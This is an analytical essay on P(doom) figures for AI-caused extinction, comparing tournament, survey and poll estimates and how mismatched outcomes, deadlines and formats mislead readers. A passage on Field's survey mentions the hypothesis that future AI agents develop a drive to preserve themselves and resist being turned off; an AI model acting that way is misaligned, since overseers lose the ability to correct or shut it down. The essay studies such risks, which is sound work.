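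Participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for 5 AI experts, though five experts are too few to tell us much. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if the same skill also helped people predict world events. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored better mainly because they could predict one another, and they are a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together.

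The disagreement had little effect on priorities. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. They disagreed only about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of that money, with AI second. A person who gives extinction a low probability can still strongly want more work on AI safety, especially if they think the work is underfunded.

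The institute then brought 22 people together for a second study, half debate and half research, to find out why the two camps disagreed. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the skeptical group at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the topic and came to understand each other's arguments, but their forecasts moved hardly any closer together.

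The skeptics and the worried group did agree on some important questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

Karger takes this to mean that the groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two questions differed in outcome as well as deadline. Jhrosenberg explains that the main question for 2100 was about extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 1,000-year question also counted a disaster in which AI halves the population and greatly reduces human well-being. The skeptics may have raised their figure from 0.1% to 30% because of the longer period, the milder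 disaster or both. In any case, a reader who knew only the 0.1% figure would wrongly think the skeptics considered AI harmless.

Even people who produce the estimates can mix them up. In the same interview, Karger recalled the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause, while the medians for AI were 3% and 0.38%.

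### Fifty Nordic researchers and a Harvard audience

In another case where everyone answered the same question, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of *mänsklighetens undergång*, roughly "the downfall of humanity". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* defines this as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future.

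The question used the same deadline as the common basis and set no condition. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

Respondents at the two ends of the range disagree about the newspaper's question, whatever they think about extinction. The three professors' answers of 60–80% are only an upper limit on the probability they would give extinction, because those answers also cover a future in which people survive but are not in control. This is easy to forget when reading the Swedish phrase. Their answers also aren't comparable with the 5% or 10% medians from AI Impacts, because Omni singled out these three as the most pessimistic of the 50.

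A median or average of such a poll has to leave out people who decline to give a number. If most of them decline because they think the evidence is poor, the summary will make the field look more confident than it is.

Attendees at a Harvard event in March 2026 gave much higher answers than AI Impacts' respondents to a very similar question. Nate Soares gave a talk based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin analyzed the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event. The median answer before Soares spoke was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023.

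The Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could give 50% under this assumption and much less without it. Respondents also had to pick one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40–60% in the middle. AI Impacts' median estimate of 5% would have been on the border between the two lowest bands. Respondents who put the risk at 4% or at one in a million would all have chosen the lowest band.

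On the common basis, the Harvard median before the talk implies only that the median audience member would give extinction by 2050 a probability of at most about 60%, and even that assumes outside intervention wouldn't make things worse. Because this is an upper limit, it can't conflict with the researchers' 5%. It also isn't a guide to what the public thinks, since the audience chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

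After the event, which lasted about an hour, the median had moved to the 60–80% band. The paper reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each band, although nobody could answer 70%. The mean rose by only about 6 points, to 56.9%. A third of the respondents moved up, 7% moved down, and the rest didn't move.

An hour's lecture thus seems to have changed more minds than months of paid debate in the tournament. The audience's prior knowledge may explain much of this. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their answer and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it. Politeness or social pressure may also explain some of the rise, since people had just listened to an author argue for a high number, though the poll was anonymous.

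### Percentages and "1 in X"

Estimates that share an outcome, deadline and condition still aren't comparable if people gave them in different formats. Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues gave participants from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Participants then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI was 1 in 30 million.

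| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The factor of 750,000 that people sometimes mention in discussions of AI risk therefore applies to extinction from any cause. The factor for AI is slightly smaller.

The graduates apparently had no settled belief about extinction and based their answers on how the question was asked. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, while showing a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents encourages very small ones. The low answers may not mean, then, that people really think extinction is almost impossible. They also look wrong, since the graduates' median for all causes together was less than a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million per century for asteroids alone.

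The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. A better test would also ask for percentages after showing the same rare events, written as 0.0003% and 0.00001%, and for "1 in X" after showing common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

The graduates' answers also don't show how far experts' figures would move. Many AI experts had thought about the risk before the tournament, and superforecasters regularly work with small probabilities, so both groups are probably harder to sway than the graduates. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%. The two groups might still disagree, since both used the same format, but a newspaper would report a very different "experts' estimate".

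### Numbers without grounds

A common basis makes figures comparable but not more accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has adequate grounds for any of these numbers, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. If they are right, Christiano's 50% is a guess, and so is the "at most 20%" it converts to.

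Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers rely on past cases, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened, and we can learn little about superintelligence from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Scientists can also work from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they point to the tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

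Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show skill at estimating very rare events, even though a good record might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster without an explanation. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Their forecasts differ on only about 1% of events, and only slightly on those.

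With a floor of ε = 1%, the better forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is on the order of ε², or 0.0001 per event. Each score has a variance of about 0.1 due to luck, so the average over N events has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For that error to be much smaller than the advantage, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, N has to be about a trillion.

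Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters judge different events. If they judged the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under the logarithmic rule. That is a thousand times fewer than with different events, but still far more than a person could make carefully. A forecaster who always says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent reputation.

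Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers may take a figure for extinction to be the result of a tested method, as most published forecasts are. To show how little people can learn from such figures, the essay cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called her P(doom) of 15% optimistic, though the same number would alarm many people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. In a preface to their 2026 repost of the essay, they write that Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, and that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone.

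Karger replies that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A congressional hearing on extinction from AI makes sense only if the risk is large enough to matter. Once the numbers are public, participants can say they are much too high or much too low, and others can ask why. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that stated probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately.

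Karger's argument is the better of the two, because it holds even if every number is a guess. Hubinger and the median LEAP expert hold incompatible beliefs even if neither has good grounds for them, and it is useful to know this before asking about their reasons. The argument from track records is weaker, because the institute later checked the tournament experts' short-term forecasts against events and found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their long-term risk estimates.

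Neither reply would meet the standard in the Cosmos Institute essay on P(doom), which argues that a number no observation could correct is evidence about the speaker and not about the world. The essay recommends testing smaller claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. The 22 participants in the debate were partly trying to find such tests. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their minds. They expected the best question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap, though smaller claims are still worth testing for their own sake.

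A lack of grounds for the estimates isn't a reason to prefer low ones either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that policies should then also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This principle concerns how governments should act under uncertainty, and someone could accept it whether they put the risk at 0.01% or 10%.

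Another reader pointed out that unconditional figures for AI already include whatever the forecaster expects people to do about the danger, a problem that better evidence wouldn't solve. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and were certain we could divert it, the chance of it killing us would be almost zero, but only because we would act. The low number would be no reason to leave the asteroid alone. Similarly, a forecaster who gives extinction by 2050 a 1% chance may think AI is fairly harmless, or may expect a great deal of successful safety work.

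## How mismatched figures affect public beliefs about expert disagreement

Mismatched figures could mislead the public into thinking experts are more divided or more united than they are. A list of estimates from near 0% to 99.99% makes experts look deeply divided. The claim that "half of AI researchers" see a 10% chance of extinction makes a divided field look as if it largely agrees. Nobody appears to have measured how often readers draw either conclusion. The evidence consists of writers' published conclusions, polls about people's own fears, one small experiment, and studies of other subjects.

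### Scattered or agreed

In September 2026 Axios told its readers that the chances of doom "really depend on who you ask". It gave Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Yann LeCun's remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, then described Elon Musk's 20%, Dario Amodei's 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% as "similarly scattered". Someone who believed the chance was 20% could have given any of those last three estimates. Most of the scatter comes from Yampolskiy and LeCun.

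The word "half" creates the opposite impression, although it follows from the definition of a median and doesn't show how much researchers agree. If the median had been 0.1%, a journalist could have written that half of AI researchers see at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the lower quartile was 1%, so a headline could have said just as truthfully that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less.

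The headline also leaves out people who reject the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part.

### What a wide range shows

Some commentators conclude from the survey results that the field can't agree on anything. They argue that laypeople can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there is none here. Their case is stronger than one based on a list of famous people's estimates. The survey's respondents answered the same question or very similar ones, so a researcher who answers 1% really does disagree with one who answers 25%.

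At least three quarters of the respondents in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more. This makes it fairly clear that most of these researchers don't consider the danger negligible, but not whether they put it at 2% or 20%. That difference may not matter for policy, since people who put the risk at 2% and 17% could easily want the same safety rules.

A HuffPost Greece article that credits New Scientist reports P(doom) estimates from near 0% to over 95%, and draws a different conclusion from the spread. It argues that when answers to the same question cover almost the whole range from zero to certainty, we clearly don't yet have a reliable scientific way to answer it.

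The people quoted weren't answering the same question, but even if they had been, the spread of their answers wouldn't show whether a good method of estimating the risk exists. If a hundred people guess how many coins are in a jar, their guesses will vary widely, even though counting the coins is reliable. Agreement wouldn't show that a good method exists either, because a hundred researchers who all said 10% might have read the same survey.

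The conclusion may still be right because, as the article later notes, estimates of AI risk lack records and theories comparable to those behind estimates of other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection, which would be equally strong if every expert agreed.

HuffPost Greece also compares risks over different time periods. It puts the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at 2–3% a year, which amounts to 87–95% over a century if the rate stays constant. A reader who compares the 2–3% with a P(doom) of 5% might think AI doom is more likely. The article also reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2030 at zero, but it gives no deadline for the other AI estimates.

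### What pollsters asked in September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news. They asked about people's own fears and wishes, not what people think experts believe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults in a YouGov survey worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In early October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% hold that view, citing an AP-NORC poll.

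These results don't show how much the public thinks experts disagree. Quinnipiac's 73% may include both people who worry because they believe experts all see a serious danger and people who worry because they believe experts have no idea what they are doing. Some people may ignore the experts' numbers altogether. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who supply several of the best-known estimates.

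Journalists can combine poll answers misleadingly too. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a Public First survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze summed this up as more than half believing that AI "could wipe out humanity". The share is 37% without the people who chose "moderate", some of whom may have had a probability of 2% in mind and others 40%.

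Changes in public concern over time don't clearly show that published estimates make people worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If alarming estimates by themselves made people worry, we would expect concern to have risen in both groups. Perhaps conservatives saw fewer of the estimates or trusted them less, but political loyalties could explain the difference equally well.

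### Experiments on numbers and disagreement

The Cosmos Institute essay describes an investment strategist who told CNBC it was 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century. It says the average viewer would take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, when it only measures the strategist's confidence. Axios writes that people outside AI labs increasingly hear a 10% P(doom) as a safety alarm rather than "a probabilistic thought experiment". Both accounts are plausible, but neither is based on data about how people interpret these figures.

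*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the closest thing to a direct test, which AI Impacts ran. Members of the American public estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to make humanity go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, including a control, and answered again. About 570 people took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

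One of the arguments was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. It was meant to make AI look risky, but people who read it lowered their estimates. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggested that people first give a higher number than they really believe, then move toward the experts' number. The commenter doubted that the typical person truly expects "a 1/9 chance of extinction".

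A simpler explanation is that participants took the experts' 5% as an answer to their own question, as any reader of a mixed list might. The 5% in the argument was for extinction, while participants were estimating the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment, assuming very advanced AI gets built. Someone who had answered 11% had no need to change it, because an expert could give 5% to the first event and 11% or more to the second. If this explanation is right, the experiment gives a first hint that mismatched figures can change beliefs. The evidence is weak because, if AI Impacts divided the main group evenly, about 45 people read each argument, too few to measure a small change reliably.

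Researchers have studied the effects of perceived expert agreement much more thoroughly in climate and health communication than in communication about AI. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,104 Americans and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Those participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points, but their own beliefs about climate change moved much less.

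*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, 90% of whom said they trusted the vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 Czechs, the most common guess was that only 50% of doctors did. The researchers told a random half of the sample the true figure. Vaccination in that half was about 4 percentage points higher than in the rest, and the difference lasted for months.

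The Czech result shows that people can seriously misjudge how much experts agree and that an accurate number can correct them. The researchers suspected that media reports had exaggerated the controversy among doctors, and lists of P(doom) estimates could well have a similar effect. But doctors mostly agreed about the vaccines, so the truth was reassuring and easy to state. An accurate message about AI would have to convey that experts differ widely, and we don't know how people would respond to that. Also, "90% of doctors" is a share of people, whereas P(doom) is a probability, and even journalists have confused the two.

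A third set of experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020), tested whether writers lose readers' trust by admitting uncertainty. The five experiments included 5,780 people in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a single number, some saw the number with a range around it, and others read in words that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. These ranges each described one measured quantity, such as the number of unemployed people. Readers might react much more strongly to a range like "10–90%" that reflects disagreement among experts.

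Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could show one group the usual list of estimates, a second group the same list with outcomes and deadlines filled in, and a third group the results of a survey in which everyone answered one question. All three groups would then guess what share of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and researchers could compare the guesses with the rough answer from AI Impacts' surveys. Each group would need about 1,560 people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in the share who say that experts "mostly disagree".

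### What researchers disagree about

A survey can also examine the reasons behind the estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, starts with the usual contrast between Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's "effectively zero", but doesn't report any probabilities from the people surveyed. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

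| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
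| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These researchers agree on some points and disagree on others. The first two percentages add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them must think both that others exaggerate the danger and that researchers should still be concerned about it. Those respondents would be hard to place on a scale from "doomer" to skeptic.

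Field sees two worldviews in the answers. Some respondents think of future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. If this is right, two P(doom) figures may differ because the researchers have different ideas of what AI will be, and they could argue about those ideas directly.

In Field's survey, people who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned. Field asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. The better they knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

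Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 respondents the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. The few safety researchers (their averages are consistent with a group of seven) came mostly from a single fellowship program. They knew the terms well and were far more concerned than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation.

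Field's own experiment doesn't support the explanation either. Participants read a randomly chosen short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a WIRED article that didn't discuss existential risk. None of the warnings produced a statistically significant change in people's views, though a few minutes of reading may be too little to make up for years of unfamiliarity.

Even this study misstates one of its own results in its abstract, which says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. A writer who copied the abstract would make AI researchers look less informed than they are.

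Field acknowledges that the sample is small and that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey.

### Drop the term, define it or ask something else

Isaac King wants people to stop talking about P(doom), and similar doubts appear on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Without the term, interviewers would have to name an event when they ask for a probability, which would be an improvement.

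But people would still garble the answers, as they did with Evan Hubinger's, even though his named both an outcome and a deadline. Banning the word would also do nothing about the hundreds of figures already in circulation.

Others keep the term "p(doom)" and add the missing information. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by their reasons, from those who think outside controls on AI will be enough to those who think nobody can solve alignment. It marks people who build or fund the systems, and warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions differ between estimates. Grouping by reasons is more useful than sorting by the size of the estimate, because two people can arrive at 20% for very different reasons. But somebody has to judge what each person's reasons are, and a person who gave a number in one sentence of an interview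 may not have explained any.

A figure can be hard to quote fairly even when the person who gave it explains it at length. Like Hinton, *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives two numbers: 42.22% as an "inside view" and 17.42% with all things considered. Both are higher than the year before. A modest part of the increase came from new evidence, and most of it came from correcting a method that had lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten. Someone who saw only the old and new totals would think the year's events had been terrifying. The two decimal places also suggest a precision that nobody has.

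A third proposal is to ask about policies instead of probabilities. People with very different estimates often support similar policies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that 57% of the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 put the risk at 40% or higher beforehand, while 93% agreed that it should be a global priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Such answers are more useful to a legislator than a median estimate of 5% or 50%.

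But policy questions have the same weakness as questions about risk. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and that 47% preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% chose the option of a pause. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A newspaper could print "30%", "48%" and "very few" as three measures of support for halting AI, and readers would think the public had no stable opinion.

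People can also support a policy for reasons unrelated to extinction. CBS found more pessimism about AI among those who expect it to take jobs, and some of them may want restrictions for that reason. Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems, though they don't yield probabilities. In a survey that Responsible AI UK describes, a University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?"

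Defining the figure each time seems the best of these remedies for a journalist, because it also works for numbers that people have already given. It costs some space, and sometimes the honest result is a sentence saying that the speaker named no outcome or deadline. Max Tegmark's claim in Time, that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, would become much longer:

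In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 162 machine learning researchers estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. At least half of them put it at 10% or higher. The question had no time limit and did not require them to assume that anyone would build such AI.
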